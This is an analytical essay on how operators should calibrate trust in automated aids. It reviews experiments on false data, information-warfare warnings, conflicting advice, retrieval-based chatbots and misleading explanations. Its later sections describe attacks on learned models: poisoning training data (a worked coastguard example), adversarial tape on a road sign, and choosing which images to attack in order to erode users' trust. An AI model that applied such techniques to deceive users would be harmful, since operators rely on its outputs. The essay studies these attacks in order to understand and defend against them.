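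Suppose, with invented numbers, that the soldier's sector holds 60 enemy vehicles and 40 friendly ones, and that every friendly vehicle has a transponder that responds 95 times in 100. If she checked all 100 vehicles, she would get "unknown" for the 60 enemies and two friends, so about 97 per cent of the unknowns would be enemies. Then an allied unit brings in 30 vehicles without transponders. Now 92 vehicles come up as "unknown", and only 65 per cent of them are enemies. If she kept firing on unknowns, about one target in three would be friendly, up from one in 31.

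The device works as well as before, and nobody has tampered with its data. It correctly shows that it received no reply, but a missing reply is now only weak evidence of an enemy, where it used to be strong evidence. A "friend" answer is as reliable as before, because a vehicle without a transponder can't produce it. So the soldier should lower her trust only in the no-reply answer, in one area, from the hour the allies arrive. Rating the equipment and the data separately would not capture this, since both are fine.

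### Trust as a probability

In 1998, Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman proposed modelling trust as the probability that an aid's output is right, given the features of the situation. In the example, the soldier's trust that "unknown" means "enemy" is 0.97 if every friendly vehicle has a transponder and 0.65 if 30 of them don't. The question of how much she trusts the device is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the situation.

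The features can be anything that bears on whether the output is right, such as the forces in the area, the age of the data, the output itself or the result of a check. A soldier learns them at different times, so her trust should change during a mission even if the aid doesn't. Two soldiers can also reasonably disagree about the same output if only one of them has heard about an allied unit in the area.

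In these terms, global trust is a person's average trust over all situations. Trust becomes piecemeal when the person considers the state of the machine and the state of the data.

There are too many possible situations for an operator to learn from experience how reliable an aid is in each one. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, so an operator who has used an aid 500 times has no track record for most of them. She has to work out the probabilities from what she knows about the aid. The soldier can do this without having seen anyone fire on an allied vehicle by mistake, as long as she knows that the device depends on transponders and that the new arrivals have none. The model therefore sets a standard for good judgement, and experiments have to test whether people come close to it.

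### What a wrong output is evidence of

The same reasoning applies when an output turns out to be wrong and the operator wants to know why. Suppose that at any time there is a 1 per cent chance that the machine is faulty and a 5 per cent chance that its data are corrupted. For simplicity, assume that the two never occur together, which leaves a 94 per cent chance of neither. A faulty machine gives a wrong output 50 per cent of the time, and corrupted data lead to one 80 per cent of the time. Even a working machine with uncorrupted data is wrong 5 per cent of the time, because its outputs are estimates.

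| | Machine fault | Data corruption | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| Chance of a wrong output | 50% | 80% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs in 10,000 cases | 50 | 400 | 470 |
| Probability after a wrong output | 5.4% | 43.5% | 51.1% |
| Probability after the equipment also passes a test | 0.3% | 45.8% | 53.9% |

In 10,000 cases, 920 outputs are wrong. Dividing the number in each group by 920 gives the fourth row. An ordinary error is still the most likely explanation, but the probability of corruption has risen from 5 per cent to more than 40 per cent.

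Now suppose a technician tests the equipment and it passes. The test misses 5 per cent of faults and never fails a sound machine, so only 2.5 of the 50 wrong outputs from faulty machines remain, out of a new total of 872.5. The probability of a machine fault drops to 0.3 per cent. The probability of corruption rises slightly, from 43.5 to 45.8 per cent, because a machine fault is now a less likely explanation. An operator who takes the pass as reassurance about the data is therefore making a small error.

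Before any error, the chance that the next output would be wrong was 9.2 per cent. After one error, it is 40 per cent if the cause is still present. Passing the equipment test lowers it only to 39.5 per cent. Suppose the operator also compares the data with an independent source, which would expose corruption 90 per cent of the time. If the equipment passes its test and the comparison exposes no corruption, the probability of corruption falls to about 8 per cent and the chance of another wrong output to about 11 per cent.

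The situation changes the probabilities in the first row of the table. In a strait where corruption affects 40 per cent of cases instead of 5, corruption is 90 per cent likely after a wrong output. If lightning has just struck the mast and the probability of a machine fault is 20 per cent, then after the same wrong output a machine fault is 56 per cent likely and corruption 23 per cent. An operator who always blames the equipment, or always blames the data, will therefore be right in some situations and badly wrong in others.

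### Giving people a reason for the failure

An operator who learns the cause of a failure can skip most of this inference. In *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids*, Bisantz and Seong tested whether the stated cause affects trust. Daly's summary of the Buffalo group's experiment on failure causes lists three conditions: sabotage, a hardware or software failure, and no specified cause. The researchers looked at how well participants decided, which information they selected and how they rated their trust.

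The experiment gave "some support" to the factors in the researchers' theoretical framework, and Daly concludes only that different causes "may impact" people's trust in a system and their use of it. Scores on the trust scale did differ between conditions.

Even a large effect would have been hard to interpret, because sabotage, unlike a hardware failure, is deliberate and may affect the data rather than the equipment. If people trusted the aid less after sabotage, they might have been reacting to either difference. An experiment could separate these reactions with four scenarios: a part wears out, a saboteur damages a part, a database goes out of date, and an enemy forges an entry. It would also need separate ratings of trust in the equipment and in the data.

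### False labels on equipment that worked

Fields (2001), in *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust*, came closer to studying a sound machine with false data. The equipment in two simulated command posts worked properly, and the false information was about the identity of aircraft.

The first experiment involved 56 operators from AWACS aircraft, which are flying radar stations and command posts, and the analysis covered 55 of them. Each operator directed armed drones to identify incoming aircraft and stop hostile ones. Fields told them that the computer and the drones' sensors were 100 per cent accurate, but that the data travelled over an unclassified network that an enemy could attack. Operators who doubted an aircraft's identity could ask a simulated AWACS crew by message.

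Five minutes in, every participant received a warning that somebody had attacked the network and that a security force believed it had dealt with the threat. About ten seconds later, two new aircraft appeared. For roughly half the participants, both labels were false, with the friendly aircraft shown as hostile and the hostile one as friendly. Fields also told some participants that the security force was 90 per cent effective and others that it was 60 per cent effective.

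Neither difference detectably affected whether people asked for verification (*p* = 0.82 for the false labels and 0.88 for the security force). Twenty participants shot down the friendly aircraft. Three suspected the label, asked about it and learned the aircraft's true identity.

The scoring rules give a rough way to judge whether the other twenty participants were careless. Participants lost 5 points for requesting verification and 100 for shooting down a friendly aircraft. If they treated all points alike, asking was worthwhile whenever the chance that a "hostile" aircraft was really a friend exceeded 5 per cent. Over the whole session of 48 aircraft, the chance was well below that, so it made no sense to ask about every one. The chance could be higher for the two aircraft that appeared right after the warning. If the security force failed 40 per cent of the time, the chance of a false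 label exceeded 5 per cent as long as a successful attack would falsify more than one label in eight. If the force failed 10 per cent of the time, the attack would have to falsify more than one in two. So participants in the 60 per cent group, at least, had good reason to check those two aircraft.

But this assumes that participants had time to work it out and remembered that they could ask. Fields suspected that the experiment had given them too much to do. They had also just completed training that repeatedly stressed the system's accuracy.

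A quiz before the simulation asked people to name the main components of the system. Fields had described the security force as an outside agency minutes earlier, yet 17 of the 55 people counted it as part of the system. The facilitators corrected them immediately, but people who can't separate a machine from the organisation that guards its network may also fail to separate it from its data, as piecemeal trust requires.

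### The second attempt

Fields redesigned the task for 38 Air Force officers, who controlled missile sites instead of drones and had fewer jobs and only 23 aircraft to deal with. They heard that an enemy might manipulate the messages reaching the computer. To make the threat vivid, the experimenter introduced two people as a network attacker and a network defender, who then went to the next room and did nothing. Nearly all participants said afterwards that they had believed in them. The defender was supposedly either 97 or 57 per cent effective. Half the participants then met four friendly aircraft that showed as hostile.

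This time, participants couldn't ask anyone for verification. Before each attack, they rated their confidence in the aircraft's identity from 1 to 5. With a higher rating, they gained more points for a correct decision and lost more for a wrong one.

Again, the false labels made no difference to average confidence (*p* = 0.97). There are at least three reasons not to conclude much from this. First, participants identified aircraft by comparing the icon on the screen with messages from the radar sites, and for the four false aircraft the two agreed, so even a careful participant would have found nothing wrong. Participants could learn of the deception only after firing, when an alarm signaled that they had destroyed a friendly aircraft.

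Second, the outcome was an average over the whole session. If a participant rated 20 aircraft and lowered her confidence by a full point only for the four false ones, her average would drop by just 0.2.

The scoring is the third problem. If a correct decision at a given confidence level gained as many points as a wrong one lost, the best strategy was to claim maximum confidence that an aircraft was hostile whenever that was more likely than not. A participant who was 60 per cent sure would then give the same answer as one who was 99 per cent sure. Fields considered this possibility and suggested that some participants had played for points.

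Describing the defender as very effective may have made participants *less* confident (*p* = 0.077), the opposite of what was expected. Fields suggests that people who had counted on good protection felt let down when the display misled them. This explanation could only apply to participants who saw false labels, and the analysis didn't test whether the effect was limited to them. The experimenters also accidentally left out the question that checked whether people remembered how effective the defender was. The thesis gives two different sizes for the effect, −0.28 in the results and −0.41 in the discussion. With 38 people and a *p*-value above the usual threshold, chance could well explain the result, so the thesis's advice that commanders might want to create doubt about their safeguards seems premature.

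In both experiments, trust in computers in general did not predict behaviour (*p* = 0.40 and 0.76), while trust in computers in an operational setting came close to doing so (*p* = 0.069 and 0.076). The two attitudes were only moderately correlated (0.37 and 0.60). The evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that people have expectations about kinds of situation and not just about computers.

### A warning without an attack

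Daly did nearly the reverse in his simulated air battle, where participants could accept or ignore the system's recommendations. Half of them read in a briefing that an information attack had disabled the system for a time, and that it was working again but the reliability of its recommendations was in question. The other half read a similar briefing without the attack. Daly had wanted to alter information during the simulation, but his computers weren't powerful enough, so no participant saw manipulated data. He also varied the workload by giving half the participants about two and a half times as many aircraft as the others.

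Each of the four groups had ten people. Their trust before the briefing was about 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, with no significant differences. Afterwards it looked like this:

| | Trust after the battle | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No attack mentioned, low workload | 4.72 | 82% |
| No attack mentioned, high workload | 4.90 | 84% |
| Attack mentioned, low workload | 3.54 | 42% |
| Attack mentioned, high workload | 3.38 | 62% |

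A few sentences in a briefing cut acceptance by half when the workload was low, although the software was the same. This is a large effect of situation on belief, but some of it may be obedience. The briefing all but told participants to doubt the recommendations, and they may have rejected them because they thought they were supposed to. They also answered the same trust questions shortly before and after, which could have made that expectation clearer.

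The two groups that had read about the attack gave about the same trust ratings, but the group with the heavier workload accepted 20 percentage points more of the recommendations. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three mouse clicks and some positioning, whereas one menu item accepted every current recommendation, so a busy participant could easily accept recommendations they doubted. By the test suggested earlier for separating trust from reliance, the extra acceptance didn't come from trust.

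Daly concludes that workload moderates the link between trust and use, meaning that workload matters more when trust is low. If so, its effect should be larger in the groups that read about the attack than in the others. It was larger by about 18 points, but Daly compared the groups in pairs and didn't test this difference itself. A test calculated from his averages and the variation within groups just misses the usual threshold for significance (*t* = 1.98 with 36 degrees of freedom, *p* ≈ 0.055). The conclusion may well be right, but ten people per group provide only limited evidence for it.

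Daly reports a correlation of 0.68 between trust and use across all 40 people. The briefing lowered both, so they would be correlated across the whole sample even if, within each group, the more trusting people used the recommendations no more than anyone else.

### Suspicion

Daly found that information warfare lowered trust and use, and presents this as contrary to Fields, who found no effect. But the two experiments tested different things. Fields warned all the participants and then showed false data to half of them, while Daly warned half and showed false data to nobody. Together the results suggest that people respond to what they hear about an attack and hardly at all to the corrupted data itself, as one would expect if good forgeries are hard to tell from real data.

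This matters for research on suspicion because a suspicious operator has low trust and also thinks that somebody may be deceiving her. Ideally, she then looks for evidence, as the three AWACS operators did when they queried the false label. In the air battle, participants rejected 58 per cent of the aid's recommendations when they had time, although nobody had sabotaged the aid. Their attitude may have suited the situation described to them, but there was no false data for them to find.

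A better experiment would cross the two designs, so that some people get a warning, some get false data, some get both and some get neither. Suppose that 10 out of 100 outputs are false. Without a warning, an operator rejects 1 of the false outputs and 5 of the 90 true ones. With a warning, she might reject 6 false outputs and still only 5 true ones, which would make her more discerning. Or she might reject 6 false outputs and 54 true ones. She would then be rejecting 60 per cent of both kinds, so the warning would not have helped her tell them apart. A single rating of trust would fall in both cases.

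Research suggests that suspicion doesn't come easily. Daly reviews work by McCornack and colleagues on "truth bias", the tendency to stop verifying what another person says as trust develops. Biros extended the idea to information from computers. Related research on "automation bias" describes people who let an aid replace their own search for information. They miss problems that the aid doesn't report, and they follow wrong recommendations without checking them against other evidence.

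People sometimes follow a wrong output even when they can see evidence against it. In a 1997 study by Conejo and Wickens, as Daly describes it, pilots used a tool that directed their attention to targets. When it pointed to the wrong object, the pilots were still very likely to choose that object, although they knew what the real target was and could see it on the display. This failure differs from the one in the command posts, where the participants had nothing on their screens to contradict the label.

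### When a person and a machine disagree

In practice the contradicting evidence often comes from another person. In 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course. Their automated systems told one crew to descend and the other to climb. An air traffic controller, apparently unaware of the other plane's path, told the second crew to descend. The first crew obeyed its automated system, the second obeyed the controller, and the planes collided.

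*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) uses this accident to introduce an experiment on conflicting advice. The accident also shows why asking whether people should trust humans or machines isn't enough. The automated instruction was correct, and the controller may have been good at his job. The right choice depended on which of them had the relevant information about the other plane at that moment. A crew that thinks "controllers are usually right" is relying on their average performance on ordinary days.

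In the experiment, 126 students chose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map, which represented the automated aid, showed where bombs had gone off and where insurgents were active. It recommended one route only implicitly, by showing that the route had the fewest bomb sites and the least hostile ground next to it. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route based on separate information. Participants saw the map first, the video first or both at once. They picked a route, then filled in questionnaires about their trust in each source, their workload and how risky the situation seemed.

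People who felt more risk trusted the officer more (standardised coefficient β = 0.23, *p* = 0.004). This association is modest. Someone who felt one standard deviation more risk than average, about one point on the five-point scale, trusted the officer about a quarter of a standard deviation more. Risk was unrelated to trust in the map, but people who reported a higher workload trusted the map less (β = −0.25, *p* = 0.005). People with a generally trusting disposition trusted both sources more, and this was the strongest predictor in each case (β = 0.50 for the officer and 0.33 for the map).

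These are correlations, because Pearson and colleagues gave everyone the same task and didn't vary the risk or the workload. Perhaps distrusting the map caused the higher workload, because people then had to work out the route themselves. Everyone also saw conflicting advice, so the study can't show how conflict affects trust compared with agreement. The workload questionnaire had poor internal consistency (0.49, where researchers usually want at least 0.7), and risk was measured with a single question. The three predictors are reported to explain 23 per cent of the variation in trust in the map, but the accompanying *F* statistic corresponds to about 17 per cent.

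The trust questions about "the system" referred to the map, so a student who thought the bomb reports were out of date could only record that doubt by giving the map a lower trust rating.

An earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes, with 40 participants, seems to contradict these results. Pearson and colleagues report that people in it relied more on automation when the risk was high. But that experiment didn't measure trust, whereas the convoy study reports trust ratings but doesn't analyse which route people chose. Both findings could hold, because somebody may trust a human adviser more when lives are at stake and still follow the map. Pearson and colleagues recommend measuring trust and reliance together for this reason.

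The same caution applies to workload. Busy students trusted the map less. Busy participants in the air battle accepted more recommendations, but trust ratings there hardly changed with workload. Pearson and colleagues suggest that working out whether an aid deserves trust takes effort that a busy person may not be able to spare. She can avoid that effort by ignoring the aid or by accepting all its output, and she probably does whichever is less work. In the air battle, accepting was much less work.

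### After an aid has erred

Recent research on AI-based aids has returned to the gap between what people think of an aid and what they do with it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies from 2021 to 2024, found through a search in November 2025, to examine what happens to trust and reliance when an AI system makes mistakes or conflicts with other information.

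One of the six, by Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024), compared advice from a human and an AI at different levels of risk. Trust in the AI fell relative to trust in the human when the risk was high, much as in the convoy study. But Fike and colleagues note that risk affected stated trust more than reliance, which fits the suggestion that the convoy study and the one by Lyons and Stokes measured different things.

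Only one of the six studies, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately introduced errors by the AI. Trust fell modestly, and reliance fell less. Fike and colleagues conclude from this that reliance does not consistently fall to match a loss of trust, and they treat the remaining reliance as a sign that people fail to adjust. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited, since most of the studies measured attitudes or the intention to use a system, and none formally analyzed calibration. Their review was also selective by design, so it can't show how rare experiments with deliberate errors are in the wider literature.

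Trust and reliance should not necessarily fall together, because relying on an aid is a choice between alternatives. Suppose a person is right 75 per cent of the time on her own, and an aid's accuracy drops from 95 to 85 per cent. She should trust the aid less but rely on it as much as before, because it is still more accurate than she is. If its accuracy then drops to 70 per cent, she should stop relying on it, unless she can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Well-judged reliance can therefore stay constant for a long time while trust declines, and then drop sharply. To show that people rely too much on an aid, an experiment has to compare the aid's accuracy with what they could have achieved without it in the same situation.

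What people believe about the cause of an error also matters. According to work by de Visser, Pak and Shaw on how trust recovers, cited by Fike and colleagues, users may attribute a failure to a temporary outside influence instead of a lasting defect, and so are slow to give up on the system. Fike and colleagues say this complicates recalibration. But some failures do have temporary outside causes, such as a burst of forged signals. In the worked example, the chance of another wrong output after an error was 40 per cent if the cause was still present. If the cause has gone, the chance returns to 9.2 per cent, and the user is right to carry on as before.

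She can find out the cause by watching later outputs, provided she can tell whether each one is right. If the cause is constant, three right outputs in a row would lower the probability of corruption from 43.5 per cent to less than 1 per cent, because corrupted data produce a right output only 20 per cent of the time. This calculation doesn't hold if an opponent chooses when to corrupt the data.

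## Can the machine be separated from its data when the aid is a learned model?

Engineers decide in advance how a satellite receiver will process signals, and forged signals don't change that processing. A learned model, such as an image classifier or a chatbot, gets its processing from examples, called training data. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit these examples. When somebody later uses the model, it receives other data, such as a camera image, a question or a document.

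A user can still judge a learned model's inputs separately from the machine, as an officer can with satellite signals. She can't separate the training data from the machine, because they have already shaped how it processes inputs. If *D* stands for the training data and *x* for the input, the output is *f*_D(*x*) instead of *f*(*x*). A sound machine produces a wrong output when *x* is false, but false training data make the machine itself faulty, so it can produce a wrong output even when *x* is true.

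### How training data become part of the machine

Suppose a coastguard's program learns to tell fishing boats from patrol boats by their length. It averages the lengths of the examples in each group and puts the dividing line halfway between the two averages. Ten fishing boats average 20 metres and ten patrol boats average 60, so the line falls at 40. Then somebody slips in ten false records of 60-metre fishing boats. The average for fishing boats rises to 40 metres, and the line moves to 50. The program now labels a 45-metre patrol boat as a fishing boat, although the sensor measured its length correctly.

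An operator who suspects the data and measures the boat again will get 45 metres again. If the training had been sound and somebody had forged the measurement as 35 metres, the program would have given the same wrong label, but a second measurement would have corrected it. Deleting the ten false training records, by contrast, has no effect until somebody retrains the program without them.

Ordinary tests can easily miss the damage. The program still classifies every boat as it did before, except those between 40 and 50 metres. If patrol boats of that size make up 2 per cent of traffic, its accuracy drops by only two percentage points. In this example anyone can look up the cutoff length, but a modern model has far too many parameters for a user to find a fault by reading them.

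The boundary between data and machine can also shift over time. If developers later train the model on reports it received in use, a false report that was once bad input becomes part of the machine, as the misleading exercises did when analysts turned them into rules.

### Inputs that exploit a weakness in the model

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) write in *When AI Persuades* that attacks on AI usually alter a model's inputs, its parameters or its training data. Some altered inputs are harder to classify than ordinary data corruption. For example, researchers found that one piece of black tape on a speed limit sign made a self-driving car's vision system misclassify the sign. The camera delivered an accurate picture of the taped sign, and a human driver would presumably have read it correctly. The error came from a weakness in how the model processes pictures.

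Any sound receiver that accepts forged satellite signals will compute the same false position, so the fault is in the signals. With a learned model, we can check where the fault is by showing the same input to a person or a differently built model. If that person or model reads it correctly, the weakness is in the original model, even though somebody had to tamper with the scene to exploit it.

The tape example comes from *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, in which Lu, Li and colleagues tested how attacks of this general kind affect the people using a model. They analysed data from 225 online workers in the United States, who sorted pictures of birds into nine species. For each picture, participants gave their own answer, saw the model's answer and then made a final choice. The model correctly classified about 96 per cent of unaltered test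 pictures.

The researchers altered five of the first 16 pictures so that the model would name the wrong species. For some participants they picked the five at random, and for others they picked pictures that people tend to be confident about. They also varied whether the wrong answer was a random species or the species least similar to the bird by the model's own measurements. The last ten pictures were unaltered, and the model was right about all of them.

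On those ten pictures, participants relied less on the model if the earlier attacks had been on pictures of birds that people were confident about (*p* = 0.031). They also reported somewhat less trust, though this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). The choice of pictures accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in either measure, and the kind of wrong answer had no significant effect.

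Even the result for reliance is less certain than it seems, because it counts all agreement with the model. When Lu and colleagues counted only the cases where people switched to the model's answer, they found no significant difference. All four groups also experienced attacks, so the experiment can't measure how much attacks reduce trust.

Participants saw only a wrong label, so an attack looked to them like any other mistake. Those who relied on the model less for the last ten pictures gave up advice that was always right, but they couldn't know that the attacks had stopped.

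It makes sense that errors on easy birds would do more damage to trust, because a person who recognises a gull has independent evidence that the model is wrong. Errors on hard birds are more likely to go unnoticed. An attacker who wants people to abandon the model should therefore target pictures of easy birds, while one who wants them to accept false answers should target hard ones.

Few other studies give figures for how people respond to attacked models. *Position* counted 9 relevant papers among the 9,275 on a public list of research on adversarial examples. A search for 15 words such as "trust" and "behavior" left 5,719 papers. A program then compared their abstracts with descriptions of six human topics, and a manual check confirmed the nine. Four concerned trust in AI systems, and none were classified under effects on decision-making. The automatic steps may have missed some papers,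 but even ten times as many would be less than 1 per cent of the list.

*Position* also simulates attacks on a user whose trust follows the model's record. In the simulation, attacking more often doesn't always work better, because a wrong output can't mislead a user who has stopped relying on the model. This is plausible, but it comes from assumptions about people rather than observations of them.

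### An answer from a retrieved document

Many organisations have their chatbots look up documents for each question and base the answer on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The chatbot retrieves the documents at the time of use, so a user can in principle judge them separately from the model.

Suppose a passenger asks a ferry company's assistant how late she can cancel for a full refund. The current rule is 14 days before departure. The answer can go wrong in three ways:

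- The document is false. The company changed the limit from 7 days to 14, but nobody updated the page. The assistant finds the page and correctly reports that it gives 7 days.
- The model misreports a true document. The page gives 14 days, and the assistant tells the passenger 7.
- The model adds a claim found in no document. The assistant correctly reports 14 days, then adds that the company will also refund her hotel. Nothing it retrieved mentions hotels.

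A false document is corrupted input data in a sound machine, while misreporting and adding claims are faults in the machine. The passenger sees the same kind of fluent answer each time, but different checks expose the different failures:

| Check | False document | Misreported document | Added claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the answer with the document | Finds nothing wrong | Exposes the mismatch | Exposes the lack of support |
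| Compare the document with an independent source | Exposes the false page | Finds nothing wrong | Finds nothing wrong |
| Compare the answer with an independent source | Exposes a wrong answer | Exposes a wrong answer | Exposes the claim if it is false |

A passenger who only wants to know when to cancel only needs to compare the answer with an independent source. The source has to be independent because a clerk who reads the limit from the same outdated page will confirm the wrong answer. The company needs the other two checks, because they show whether it should correct the page or the assistant.

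An added claim may happen to be true, because the model could have picked it up in training. Its absence from the cited page shows only that the page doesn't support it. To establish that no document does, somebody has to search everything the assistant retrieved. (The assistant can also retrieve a true but irrelevant page, such as the refund rules for freight customers. The answer will then match the page, and the passenger has to notice that the page isn't about her.)

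Comparing an answer with the document it cites can show that the model misreported the document, but not that the document is false. Suppose the document is false in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the model misreports or adds to 5 per cent of all documents, true or false. Then 145 answers contain an error. A passenger who compares every answer with its document will catch 50 of them. Of the 950 answers that match, 95 are still wrong, so her error rate falls from 14.5 to 10 per cent, and rereading the documents won't lower it further.

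The usual word for a chatbot's false statements, "hallucination", can hide these differences. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) defines hallucinated information as plausible output that is "unfaithful to the relevant source, policy, evidence base, or decision context". An assistant that repeats the old 7-day limit is faithful to its source but not to the policy, so its answer seems to count as a hallucination even though the model worked correctly. This broad definition suits a customer, who only wants the right answer, but an engineer would need a narrower one.

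The difference may not matter much in law either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for misleading information on its website, although correct information appeared elsewhere on the site. A customer who compared the two would have noticed the conflict but would still have had to decide which to believe.

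### Do people open the sources?

Many AI search tools link to the pages behind their answers, so users can check an answer against its source with little more than a click. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) examined how often people do this by analysing the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. The data included 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18 per cent of searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the page.

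| | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences in clicking results and ending sessions remained after Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the type of query and the habits of individual users. But the study is observational, so it can't show that the summaries caused these differences. The researchers also collected the search pages in April, after the visits, and recorded at most three cited sources per summary, so they may have missed some clicks.

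The 1 per cent figure also doesn't mean that the other 99 per cent of users trusted the summary. Many searches are too trivial to check, and some people may have known the answer already or confirmed it elsewhere.

People seem to check references rarely, even when asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students put questions to nine AI systems and evaluate the answers. The students clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12 per cent, and hovered over them at about 22 per cent. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems whose references scored poorly for accuracy. The references needed checking because, as Ouyang and Narechania note, AI systems can cite irrelevant, inaccurate or invented sources. Twelve students are too few for precise estimates,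 and the systems date from July 2025.

In a larger experiment on who checks a chatbot's answers, *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with the chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. A button on each question page opened a web search for that question.

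Checking was mostly a personal habit. 82 participants visited at least one non-AI website for each of the six questions, while 63 never visited any. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit such websites (*p* < 0.001), but whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.92). The chatbot linked to its sources, but these made up only 1 per cent of the non-AI pages that participants visited.

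These results fit the idea that trust in the assistant replaces checking its information. Yazan and colleagues call this trust "prior" or "baseline", but they measured it after the task, with a short scale adapted partly from the Buffalo questionnaire. Some participants may have trusted chatbots less *because* they had checked and found mistakes. Separating the two explanations would require measuring trust before the task.

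More trusting participants were more accurate when the chatbot was right (*p* = 0.005) and less accurate when it was wrong (*p* = 0.028). Across all the questions, the two effects roughly cancelled out. A general attitude to chatbots is a kind of global trust, and it did not help participants decide which of the six answers to accept.

Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict better accuracy either. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which web sources conflict or mislead. The chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading answer in the search results, so a participant who searched the web could find the same mistake on another page and take it for confirmation. Visits to other AI tools did predict higher accuracy, but this may be specific to these six questions.

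According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues found that people were more confident in their own responses when an AI system's answers came with sources. Checking the sources helped people tell when they could rely on the system, though they still relied on some wrong answers. So a link can make people who never open it more confident in an answer, even if the linked page doesn't support that answer.

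### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

People who don't open the sources can often read an explanation instead. Fan and colleagues studied attacks that manipulate a model's explanation but leave its answer unchanged. In their experiment, 205 adults saw 40 questions from fields such as medicine, law and mathematics, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written explanations to make them convincing, varying the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for each rating.

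| Average trust | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | about 4.4 | about 4.75 |
| Ratings based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Ratings based on the participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium questions | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Hard questions | 4.72 | 4.52 |

Fan and colleagues describe trust in the two kinds of explanation as "nearly identical". This is true only of the ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation, about 65 per cent of the total. Selecting those ratings also biases the comparison, because someone who recognised an explanation as misleading would be less likely to report relying on it. Across all ratings, people trusted the right answers more, but only by about a third of a point.

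On easy questions, where people could judge for themselves, they gave much lower ratings to wrong answers. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones (*p* = 0.016). A well-written explanation seems to influence readers most when they have nothing to compare it with, which is also when they most need help.

An explanation from the model that gave the answer isn't independent evidence for it, just as the hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* weren't independent evidence of the ship's position. Blanchard and colleagues report in their review that explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources and visible inconsistencies tend to reduce reliance on wrong ones. They suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete.

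The experiment probably doesn't show how often explanations deceive people in ordinary use. The researchers discarded explanations that seemed untrustworthy, and three-quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than a useful aid would produce. Participants only rated their trust, so we don't know how many would have acted on the wrong answers.

### When the aid confirms the user's own mistake

Sometimes the user supplies the data herself. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, give the example of a pharmacist who puts the wrong medicine in a bottle, then scans it with an AI system that checks her work. The system still raises an alarm if it mistakes the medicine for another wrong one, but if it mistakes it for the prescribed medicine, it gives her a green light, which hides her error.

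To test the difference, Kim and colleagues gave 35 students 60 puzzles each. A student saw an object and had 15 seconds to choose which of five pictures showed it from another angle. A simulated AI system then reported which object was in the picture she had chosen, and she decided whether her choice had been right. Afterwards she saw the correct answer and rated her trust in the system.

The comparison covers trials in which both the student and the system were wrong:

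| | System named another wrong object | System named the object she was looking for |
|---|---|---|
| Student realised that her choice was wrong | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| Average change in trust | −0.8 | −7.0 |
| Time to decide | 4.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

After a false confirmation, students kept their wrong choice about three times in four, and decided faster. Accepting confirmations was sensible even though some were misleading, because the design made them good evidence. The system named the object the student was looking for in 80 per cent of trials if she had chosen correctly, and in only 10 per cent if she hadn't. A student who was right half the time to begin with should therefore have been about 89 per cent sure after a confirmation.

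If the system named any other object, the same student should have been about 82 per cent sure that her choice was wrong. Yet students kept their wrong choice in more than a third of the trials where the system misread it as another wrong object. On these figures, they gave too little weight to its warnings, though they may not have known how reliable the system was.

Kim and colleagues attribute the larger loss of trust after false confirmations to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. That may be part of the explanation, but a checking system that approves mistakes has failed to do what it is for, so losing more trust in it would be reasonable even without the bias.

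Agreement between a person and an aid is weaker evidence when the aid works from her input. If she fills the bottle wrongly and the scanner reads it correctly, the scanner exposes her error. But if both make matching errors, their agreement looks like independent confirmation. She can distinguish matching errors from real confirmation only by checking something neither error has affected, such as the label on the container the medicine came from.

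### Believing the advice but not the adviser

How much a person believes a piece of information can also differ from how much she trusts its source. Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, asked people about difficult legal cases, such as whether a prisoner should get parole. Participants marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, read an argument for one side and marked their opinion again. The argument came from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and the descriptions of the two were otherwise identical.

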